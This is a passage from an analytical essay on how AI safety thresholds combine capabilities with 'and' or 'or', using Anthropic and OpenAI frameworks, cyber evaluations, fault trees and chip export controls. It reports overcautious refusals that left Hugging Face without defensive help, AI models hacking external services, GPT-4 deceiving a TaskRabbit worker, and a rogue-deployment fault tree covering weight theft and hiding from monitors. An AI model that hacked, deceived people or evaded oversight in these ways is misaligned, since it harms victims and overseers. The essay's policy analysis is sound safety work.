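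As ruling out an ability became more subjective, Anthropic added sabotage risk reports, which can argue that the risk is low even if the model has the ability. The change made sense once inability was hard to establish, but it also meant that one missing skill was no longer enough to support the whole safety case.

Subjective judgements are more worrying when the people making them have a stake in the answer. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold might have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led the company to make unreasonable calls, though he is not a neutral judge.

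Such pressure is more dangerous under an all-of rule, because an assessor has to be generous about only one element to keep the trigger from firing. A phrase like "fully automate" is especially vulnerable because it doesn't specify the elements in advance, so an assessor can always point to some other part of a researcher's job that isn't automated.

Anthropic's testing has been better received than its threshold. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of autonomous research and strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out a model's full ability. But it recommends that the company replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A numerical version of the entry-level threshold, such as completing 90% of a fixed set of research tasks, would have been easier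 to check. It would not have removed every dispute, as the later argument over whether AI progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97 or 2 shows.

Anthropic was probably right that its models in early 2026 couldn't do everything a junior researcher does. But this gap was only loosely related to the harm, because a model can greatly speed up AI research while people still handle the parts it does badly. A missing ability is more reassuring under Google DeepMind's level that requires both stealth and situational awareness, because the danger there comes mainly from having the two together.

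Anthropic's current policy has a second way to fire the trigger, based on the pace of AI progress. Without that second way, the missing abilities would still have kept the trigger from firing in November 2026.

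## What happens when one ability is enough?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set off the strictest trigger in the company's framework through its hacking ability alone. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated no higher than High.

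On 1 September OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model. By then it had been tightening its controls for almost four weeks, because it had treated an unsettled finding as a positive one. If the rule had required action only once a model was shown to meet the threshold, no Critical safeguards would have been due until two days before the release.

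Astra's ratings in the three areas that OpenAI tracks were all different, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Area | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system |
| Biology and chemistry | High | Passed OpenAI's indicative level on three of four High tests and on none of the four current Critical tests |
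| AI self-improvement | Below High | Solved 78% of a set of real research bugs, short of OpenAI's indicative level |

If OpenAI had required Critical ability in all three areas, Astra would have met one of the three requirements. Even a rule that required only High ability in all three would not have applied to it.

### Which route did Astra take?

A model can reach Critical either by building zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or by running novel attacks from start to finish. The September evidence mostly supports the first route. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and stepped in only to keep the test safe and check the results. Astra had a working attack on a browser build after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the released version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12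 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in 12 hours.

The benchmark results are less convincing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known browser flaws into attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days in the process.

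Two products are not obviously "many" critical systems, and outside testing leaves some doubt about whether they were "hardened". The security company Irregular set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database system and a mobile phone. But it never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI is withholding the names of the products it tested while their makers fix the flaws, so outsiders can't check whether Irregular had a stricter standard for "hardened" than OpenAI.

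The second route had some support too. Astra solved nine of ten multi-stage operations on CyScenarioBench at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on the same benchmark in February. The improvement is big, but it doesn't show that the attacks were novel or the targets hardened.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provided better evidence on 1 December. Its Zero Energy test is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

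| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The test conditions favoured the attacker. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. A company with staff watching its network would be harder to attack. Still, the models carried out whole operations without human help, which is what the second route covers.

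If OpenAI had joined the routes with "and" instead of "or", it would have had fairly weak evidence on the second route in September, and could have released Astra under its High safeguards three months before AISI published this result.

Irregular scored Astra at 100% for both network attacks and exploiting vulnerabilities, but at 52% for evading defences, about the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking the previous winter. An all-of cyber definition that included evasion and required, say, 80% on each ability would still not cover Astra.

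### What the rating changed

The rating first affected OpenAI's own work. From 7 August, the company paused any internal activity involving Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. Automated monitors check Astra's written reasoning and actions, and alert staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also required the model to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before it became generally available to employees as a coding agent.

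The framework calls for a complete halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced its first controls together with the finding. Work did not stop entirely, but Axios reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads were still on hold.

OpenAI's two-week pause in training that summer had a different cause. It followed the July incident in which two other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. Astra took no part in the hack, but the pause covered some of its training, so both developments delayed its release. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who put the delay at "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause and then because OpenAI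 took extra time over safety. OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra, the biggest of them until 28 August, which either development could explain.

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use the model's full hacking ability.

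OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop everyone else's legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When a check interrupts a task, ChatGPT users may be able to review and resume it, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

The Critical rating does not seem to explain all of this, judging by OpenAI's figures for how often its models completed two kinds of defensive work. Daybreak Blue is the programme's tier with looser limits for approved defenders.

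| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system to test its defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had only a High rating, and its standard version already refused or failed nearly all of these requests. Defenders without special access therefore seem to have lost most help with such requests at the High threshold, which is below Critical. The Critical rating had more effect on OpenAI's internal security and its monitoring of what the model does on its own.

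### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had acted on a single ability more than a year earlier. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, because of the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with such a weapon to someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It applied the safeguards even though the model was still below the thresholds for AI research.

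In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their own software. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

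Mythos Preview finished that attack in only 3 of its 10 attempts. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it made occasional mistakes, and by that standard this record might have counted as a missing ability. Anthropic instead judged the danger by the model's best attempts.

No written trigger seems to have required the restriction, since Anthropic's scaling policy has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and AI research but none for hacking. An any-of list doesn't cover abilities it leaves out. Anthropic chose to impose the restriction anyway, but another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have decided differently.

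### What over-coverage costs

Adding an element to an any-of trigger can widen its coverage but never narrow it. Suppose each ability on a list is present in 20% of new models, independently of the others. A trigger with one element covers 20% of models, one with three covers 49%, and one with six 74%. If the abilities always arrive together, the figure stays at 20% however long the list is. The burden of this wider coverage is therefore greatest when models are strong in some abilities and weak in others, which is also when an any-of rule is most useful. These figures exclude false alarms, which also accumulate with each added test.

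Drafters may not notice that an any-of definition is becoming too broad, because each addition looks reasonable by itself and nobody wants to leave out a danger as serious as nuclear weapons. But a trigger that covers nearly every new model no longer helps anyone decide which models need the most attention. OpenAI may be close to this point with its High ratings. It treats GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-6 family, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI also expects that cyber misuse may be viable with any frontier model.

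Ratings can also become permanent. OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, then did the same for GPT-5 that August and for all three GPT-6 models in September 2026. Models rarely lose abilities, so a correct rating should last. Precautionary ratings are a concern because a company adopts them when it can't rule out an ability, and may then never find a way to withdraw them.

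OpenAI's scoring of its biology tests makes a High rating harder to withdraw. When a model refuses a question, OpenAI counts the refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% without this adjustment and 90% with it, against an indicative level of 80%. The safety training that goes with a High rating can therefore raise the score that supports the rating, by causing more refusals. Refusals alone don't explain Astra's rating, because it passed two of the other three tests without any adjustment. However, OpenAI thinks that the laboratory-knowledge test and one of those two may have become too easy to be informative.

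OpenAI could break this loop by running its High tests on a version of the model that it has trained not to refuse, as it already does for some of its Critical tests. Another way out is to study whether the models help people in real laboratories, which OpenAI acknowledges may change its conclusion.

The third drawback is that a narrow danger may trigger a broad duty, which sometimes hurts the people working on safety. When Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's models in July, it first asked Anthropic's models for help. They refused, Forlini reports, and the company had to use an open Chinese model. A safeguard meant to stop attackers left a victim with fewer tools, and anyone willing to use an open model could avoid it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also describes high refusal rates for defenders across frontier models.

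### Can the safeguard match the ability?

Much of this burden comes from what a rule requires, not from the "or" in its definition. One ability can trigger a rule that requires safeguards against that ability only. If a model's knowledge of pathogens triggered such a rule, the model would need filters on biology, but its users could still write software with it.

Claude Opus 4 best supports this reply. Anthropic aimed its new filters at weapons and expected them to cause refusals on only a very narrow set of topics. It couldn't limit its security measures to weapons-related abilities, because someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities. But security against theft mostly burdens the company, so the broader protection affected users little.

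Matching was harder with Astra. OpenAI runs separate access programmes for biology and cybersecurity, and a biologist with approval for one doesn't need the other. Within cybersecurity, a filter can't sort requests by topic, because an exploit that proves a flaw is real may also work for an attacker, so OpenAI decides by user instead. Daybreak Blue restores most of the defensive work in the table above, while Astra still fully completes only 3.5% of the requests in a separate evaluation of advanced cyber tasks, many of them outside what the programme is meant to allow. This helps defenders who can get approval, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software and hasn't applied can still use only the standard version.

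OpenAI has good reason to monitor nearly all work in which Astra uses tools, whether or not it concerns security, because a model that can hack might do so during some other task. Nobody asked OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, so a filter on users' requests would not have been enough. Although hacking is a narrow ability, the danger extends beyond security work, and a narrower duty would have missed part of it. The drawback of broad monitoring is that it causes false stops, and OpenAI has published no figure for how often they happen.

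Anthropic at first withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, including people who wanted help with a translation or a spreadsheet, rather than trying to restrict only the ability in question. About two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Narrow safeguards were therefore possible, but they weren't ready when the ability appeared. Withholding the whole model was a crude way to gain time, and probably a sensible one given how quickly the ability had grown.

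The reply to the over-coverage objection works only where the duty can vary. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, any one of the precursor traits leads to the same ban, so a model that is good at hacking would be illegal even if it were used only for translation. The objection is therefore much stronger against that bill than against the company frameworks, even though both use "or".

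## Can a missing ability be supplied from outside, or withheld on purpose?

Some harms occur only if every one of several steps is completed. An all-of definition describes these harms accurately, while an any-of rule would impose a duty before any danger existed. For these harms, a missing ability protects people, but only until the AI gains it or someone supplies it from elsewhere.

### Drawing the harm as a tree

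Engineers use *fault trees* to work out which failures have to occur together. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. A fault tree traces an accident back to its causes through two kinds of junction, called AND gates and OR gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below it happens, and the event above an OR gate happens if at least one event below it does.

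Suppose the accident is that a model keeps a copy of itself running for weeks outside its developer's control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a danger of this kind, "rogue deployment", at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A simplified tree has two routes of three steps each:

outside route = steal its own weights AND obtain computers elsewhere AND hide the copy

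inside route = take over some of the developer's machines AND divert enough capacity to run a copy AND hide the copy

harm = outside route OR inside route

The two routes share their last step, so the tree involves five abilities, which can be present or absent in 32 combinations. Seven of these combinations complete at least one route. An all-of rule over the five abilities covers only one of the seven. An any-of rule covers all seven, but also 24 combinations in which the model can't finish either route. A definition that follows the tree, requiring every ability on at least one route, classifies all 32 correctly.

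The tree also shows which gaps protect people and which don't. The figures below are invented and are based on the assumptions that the model tries both routes and that the steps succeed or fail independently.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of the harm |
|---|---|
| 90% at everything | 87% |
| 10% at stealing weights, 90% at the rest | 74% |
| 10% at hiding, 90% at the rest | 10% |
| 50% at everything | 22% |

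A model that is poor at stealing weights can still take the inside route, so that weakness does little to reduce the risk. Both routes require the model to hide what it is doing, so a model that is poor at hiding would fail at either. A drafter who wants to make one ability compulsory should therefore pick one that every route needs, such as hiding.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the pathways that lead to harm, and use the map to find the abilities at which the risk would become too great. Other industries can put a number on acceptable risk. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. According to the paper, AI risk estimates are far too unreliable for that. But a drafter choosing between "and" and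 "or" only needs to know which abilities each pathway requires, and can often work that out without knowing any of the probabilities.

### Does anyone know which steps a catastrophe needs?

Morris and colleagues suggest that a narrow specialist is less likely to escape human control, which assumes that escaping requires a broad range of abilities. *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, makes a similar case. Bobby Fischer's wild conspiracy theories didn't make him worse at chess, and the essay argues that an AI could likewise be brilliant at some things and hopeless at others. Even a general AI, it argues, is likely to be flawed, especially at things nobody built it to do, such as conquering the planet.

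One reply is that developers may train an AI in most of the necessary skills anyway, because the same skills are useful in business. Its examples include strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering, running large organisations and getting people to do what the AI wants. This reply now looks stronger than the original argument, because companies want agents that can work for days and find security flaws, and they have been getting them. Hiding from the developer is more likely to remain a weakness, since no developer wants to sell that ability, though a model might pick it up from related skills.

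Nobody has seen this kind of catastrophe, so every list of required abilities is partly a guess. If a list includes a step that the harm doesn't need, a model that fails at that step will look safe when it isn't. Omitting a whole route to the harm has the same effect, and either mistake may come to light only through an accident. Omitting a step that the harm does need leads to unnecessary precautions, because models look more dangerous than they are when nobody measures the weakness that keeps people safe.

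Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it is to be sure that a tree is complete. It covers eight pathways by which a misaligned model could make a catastrophe more likely, including both routes in the tree above. Others include doing safety research badly on purpose, planting weaknesses in code for a later model to use, and influencing decisions in major governments. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's account of the argument, finds the case for stopping at eight unsatisfying because it rests on Anthropic having tried its best to think of pathways. The complaint is fair, but it is hard to see what better evidence anyone could offer that a list is complete.

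### Filling the gap

Even a correct list of abilities can mislead if evaluators test the model alone. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) raised this problem early. It listed nine dangerous abilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion and long-horizon planning, and noted that a model could sometimes outsource a specific ability to people or other AI systems.

A famous example from the same year is a test that outsiders ran before OpenAI released GPT-4, in which the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a distorted image that websites use to keep software out. GPT-4 couldn't read it. With a researcher carrying out its instructions, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve the puzzle, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked whether it was a robot. An evaluator who had recorded "can't solve CAPTCHAs" as the missing element of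 an all-of trigger would have described the model correctly but misjudged the danger, because a person could supply the missing ability.

In cases of misuse, the user willingly supplies whatever the model lacks. A model acting against its developer's wishes has more difficulty getting help, because it has to deceive, pay or persuade people, and any of them might report it. Human help is also slow. A gap that people can fill therefore still offers some protection against loss of control, and more than it does against misuse.

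Other models can supply a missing ability at machine speed. An all-of rule that requires all four abilities in the invented profiles covers none of Models A, B and C, but the three could work as a team and give each task to whichever model is best at it.

| | Long autonomous work | Breadth of cognitive ability | Self-modification | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Models A, B and C | 130 | 140 | 80 | 150 |

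The team falls short on only one element, by 20 points, whereas Model A's weakest score is 80 points short and Model B's is 70. Model C, the least impressive of the three, contributes the most here because it has the best self-modification score. Real teams would lose some performance in hand-offs between models, but a rule that tests each model separately would not test the team as a whole.

Tools and software wrappers, the programs around a model that feed it information and let it act, can also compensate for missing abilities. Long context windows partly made up for GPT-5's inability to store memories. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same gain as each technique it surveys. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase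 in compute and some more than a twentyfold one, while any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. The survey is three years old and the gains applied to particular tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide to today's models. They still suggest that a phrase like "can easily be modified to exhibit", in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, could cover a great deal.

Further training can supply a missing ability quite suddenly. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* cites coding agents, whose early versions made cascading errors and didn't speed up experienced programmers. By that account, they went from somewhat useful (Claude 3.7, February 2025) to revolutionary (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) in nine months. "Revolutionary" is a matter of opinion, but the arithmetic of long tasks makes such jumps likely. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake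 ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 22% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 78%. An evaluator who tested only single steps would see a small improvement, even though the model had gained the ability to finish most of its attempts at the whole task.

Sometimes work can be rearranged so that the missing ability isn't needed. *On Jaggedness* uses the O-ring model from economics, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, one weak task drags down a whole job, so businesses have a strong incentive to redesign jobs. The essay predicts that they will build new sequences made up only of tasks that AI does better than people.

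The same could happen with harmful sequences. An AI with different strengths than people might use different steps, which weakens any list of necessary abilities based on what people did, such as OpenAI's three requirements for a High cyber rating.

The remedy is to test the model together with the help it could realistically get. Anthropic's current threshold for new weapons does this by judging a team and a model jointly. A law could do the same more generally by specifying the resources evaluators must assume are available, such as people, money, tools and weeks of extra training. Otherwise, "the model lacks this ability" could mean that adding the ability would take anywhere from an afternoon to years of research.

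### Safety cases that depend on weakness

Developers also use missing abilities to argue that a model is safe to run, as OpenAI did when it pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex's lack of long-range autonomy. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes among its main claims the model's "inability to undermine the alignment assessment", the tests of whether the model has harmful aims. The first reason it gives is the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on the limited abilities of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.

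The August 2026 risk report has a more elaborate version. Its most important claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on to evaluate and control them. This corresponds to hiding, the shared step in the tree above. The company also argues that current models aren't capable enough to get right the many things that any of the eight pathways to catastrophe would require. This reasonably treats each pathway as an AND gate, but the eight pathways sit under an OR gate, so the argument has to hold for every one of them.

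METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

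The review was fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The published verdict is critical of Anthropic despite that veto, so it probably wasn't skewed in the company's favor.

If the main reason for thinking the risk is low is that the models are weak, that reason no longer holds once the weakness is gone. Much of the rest of the case also becomes weaker, because it depends on the models being unable to hide misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that many of Anthropic's later claims take the form "we haven't seen this kind of misalignment, so it is probably rare". That inference works only if the company would have seen the misalignment if it were common.

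Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance a model has dangerous aims, and that monitoring would reveal them 95% of the time if the model can't hide them. If months of monitoring turn up nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the model can hide its aims well enough that monitoring would reveal them only 20% of the time, the same clean record leaves the chance at about 8%. The developer might not know which figure applies, since a model that can hide its aims might also hide that ability.

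Anthropic acknowledges part of this in the limitations section of its report, where it says that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the company also became less sure that misaligned behaviour would be easy to spot.

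The fallback is to catch harmful behaviour in time, which requires several things to go right. Anthropic argues that, for most threats inside the company that it could still reverse, a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of these would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then stop the harm. This is another AND gate, because all four steps must hold. If each were 90% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time. A more capable model might need only one attempt, which would make the first step less likely to hold.

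An argument from inability also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's report covered its models as of 15 July, before it released Claude Opus 5, and METR's review appeared fourteen weeks later. METR had far more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's research threshold. The two views are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a model should reach while the risk is still low. But a company in that position needs safeguards that work on a stronger model, because it can't rely on its models' inability for much longer.

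### Nvidia's slower chips

In the examples so far, developers couldn't provide the missing ability or hadn't done so yet. A manufacturer can also deliberately leave out an ability to keep its product outside an all-of rule, as happened with US controls on selling AI chips to China.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted the most advanced chips. The test had two main elements:

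restricted = performance score of at least 4,800 AND link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second

The performance score is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Link speed, or interconnect bandwidth, is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

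Nvidia's leading chip in China, the A100, narrowly met both conditions. Within about a month, the company had a version called the A800 with the same performance but a link a third slower. It later did the same with the more powerful H100. According to Export Compliance Daily, Nvidia developed both new products to comply with the controls.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
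|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |

The H800 was more than three times over the performance limit, but the excess counted for nothing under an all-of rule.

The slower link was a handicap, and Nvidia said buyers couldn't reprogram the A800 to get around it. But they could write software that relied less on the link. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication and scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. The link was still slower, but it was much less of an obstacle to training a strong model.

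The US government changed the rule after a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed link speed from the test, and in a summary of the changes the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that a chip is now restricted if it exceeds either of two thresholds. In shortened form, the strictest category is:

restricted = performance score of at least 4,800 OR (performance score of at least 1,600 AND performance density of at least 5.92)

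Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the second branch, which sets a density threshold, a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several small ones and sell them together. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the changes are meant to counter workarounds. Officials credited the density threshold with catching the A800 and H800, but both chips score above 4,800, so removing the link-speed condition was enough to catch them.

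The link-speed element gave Chinese buyers about a year to buy chips almost as good as the restricted ones. That was long enough to matter, judging by the Bureau's reply to companies that asked for longer notice of new controls. It said a six-month wait before the 2022 rule took effect would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

Removing the link-speed element also had a drawback, because it had excluded products that were fast but unsuited to large clusters. Without it, the rule also covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games with a score of about 5,300.

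The 2023 rule didn't end the redesigns either. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only about 2,400 and had a low density, but it kept a fast link and had faster memory than the H100. That made it weak for training models but good for running trained ones. The rule didn't cover it because memory speed wasn't one of the criteria. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, and that summer it agreed to grant licences.

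An AI developer facing an all-of law could do what Nvidia did with its A800 chip and deliberately fall short on one required element, choosing whichever was easiest to give up. If a definition required hacking, planning and memory, a model that excelled at the first two but was deliberately given a poor memory would fall outside it. A customer could then supply the missing memory by attaching a database. The law should discourage this, though some deliberate gaps are worth encouraging.

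### Leaving knowledge out of a model

A developer can remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data. This leaves a gap in the ability that makes the model dangerous, whereas Nvidia cut something else.

O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

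But the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering removes information from a model and leaves its ability to read and reason, so the protection is weakest when the information is easy to find.

How long the gap lasts depends heavily on who controls the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers decides whether anyone can retrain the model and which tools it can use, so the gap could last as long as the model is in service. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with enough data and computing power can train the model further than the researchers did, and the cost of doing so will probably fall. Larger models might also infer some of what was left out of their training data, but a study of fairly small models can't settle whether they would.

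Filtering also removes the knowledge only from the model trained on the filtered data. A competitor that doesn't filter its data can release a model that has the knowledge, and anyone who wants it can use that model instead. Filtering by one company therefore delays access for less time than filtering by all the leading companies.

The safety gain is real despite these limits. A rule that made no allowance for deliberate removal would impose the same duties on a filtered model as on an unfiltered one, giving developers no reason to attempt removal. A reasonable compromise is to count the ability as absent if it stays absent after evaluators try to restore it with a stated amount of training and the tools that users will have. A developer that later adds web search or publishes the weights would have to repeat the test.

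## What designs lie between all-of and any-of?

A *k-of-n rule* applies when a model has at least k of the n abilities on a list. Any-of is the case where k is 1, and all-of is the case where k equals n. Drafters can choose a value in between if they worry that one missing ability would exempt a model from an all-of rule but don't want an any-of rule that covers almost every new model.

A 2-of-3 rule can apply with any one of the three abilities missing, so its duty begins when the second ability arrives. In the earlier example, two abilities are expected at the start of 2028 and a third at the start of 2034. The 2-of-3 duty then begins around the middle of 2028 on average, about a year after the any-of duty and five and a half years before the all-of duty.

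Counting also makes a rule less sensitive to testing errors. With the three tests from the earlier worked example, a 2-of-3 rule covers a model that has all three abilities 97% of the time, compared with 73% for all-of. It covers a model with none of them 0.7% of the time, compared with 14% for any-of. Most of its mistakes involve models near the threshold. It misses 18% of models with exactly two abilities and wrongly covers 9% of models with only one.

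A count's main weakness is that it treats every ability as equally important. Model A, the hacking specialist, has one of the four abilities in the invented profiles, so a 2-of-4 rule doesn't cover it. The result also depends on how the drafter divides the list. If "cyber attack" were split into finding flaws and exploiting them, Model A would probably have both and would meet a 2-of-5 rule without having changed.

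### Duties that grow with the count

The number of listed properties a system has can also determine how strict its obligations are. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, has proposed tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is strong in autonomy, GPT-4 in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in intelligence.

| Strong in | Before training | Before release | Invented model |
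|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Model C |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case | Model A |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits | None |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, plus requirements such as a permanent off switch | Model B |

Model A counts as strong in intelligence because Aguirre judges a narrow system by the tasks it does best. Model B presumably has all three properties, and its poor self-modification doesn't matter because that isn't one of them.

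With tiers, one missing property reduces a developer's duties instead of removing them, so less depends on any single finding. But Model A could still face very light duties. Aguirre sees this problem and suggests that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, which in effect adds an "or" for particularly dangerous subjects.

Two other parts of the scheme don't use tiers. Strict liability applies only to systems with all three properties, so a developer can avoid it by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. The scheme also bans any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations or run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, whatever its abilities, until countries agree to lift the cap.

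Tiers also go out of date. Leading AI agents in late 2026 can work for days across many subjects, so most would probably fall in the tier for all three properties, and the scheme would no longer separate the more dangerous agents from the rest.

### Any of several complete sets

A drafter who knows which abilities are dangerous together can list those combinations. The rule then applies to a model that has every ability in at least one combination, as in (A and B) or (C and D). If each combination is one route to harm, the rule has the same structure as a fault tree.

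Any rule under which gaining an ability never ends a duty can be written as a list of sets, where the duty applies to a model that has every ability in at least one set. All-of is a single set containing every ability, any-of is a list of one-item sets, and 2-of-3 is (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C). Excluding the rules that always or never impose the duty, there are 18 such rules for three abilities and 166 for four, so a drafter who considers only all-of and any-of overlooks most of the options.

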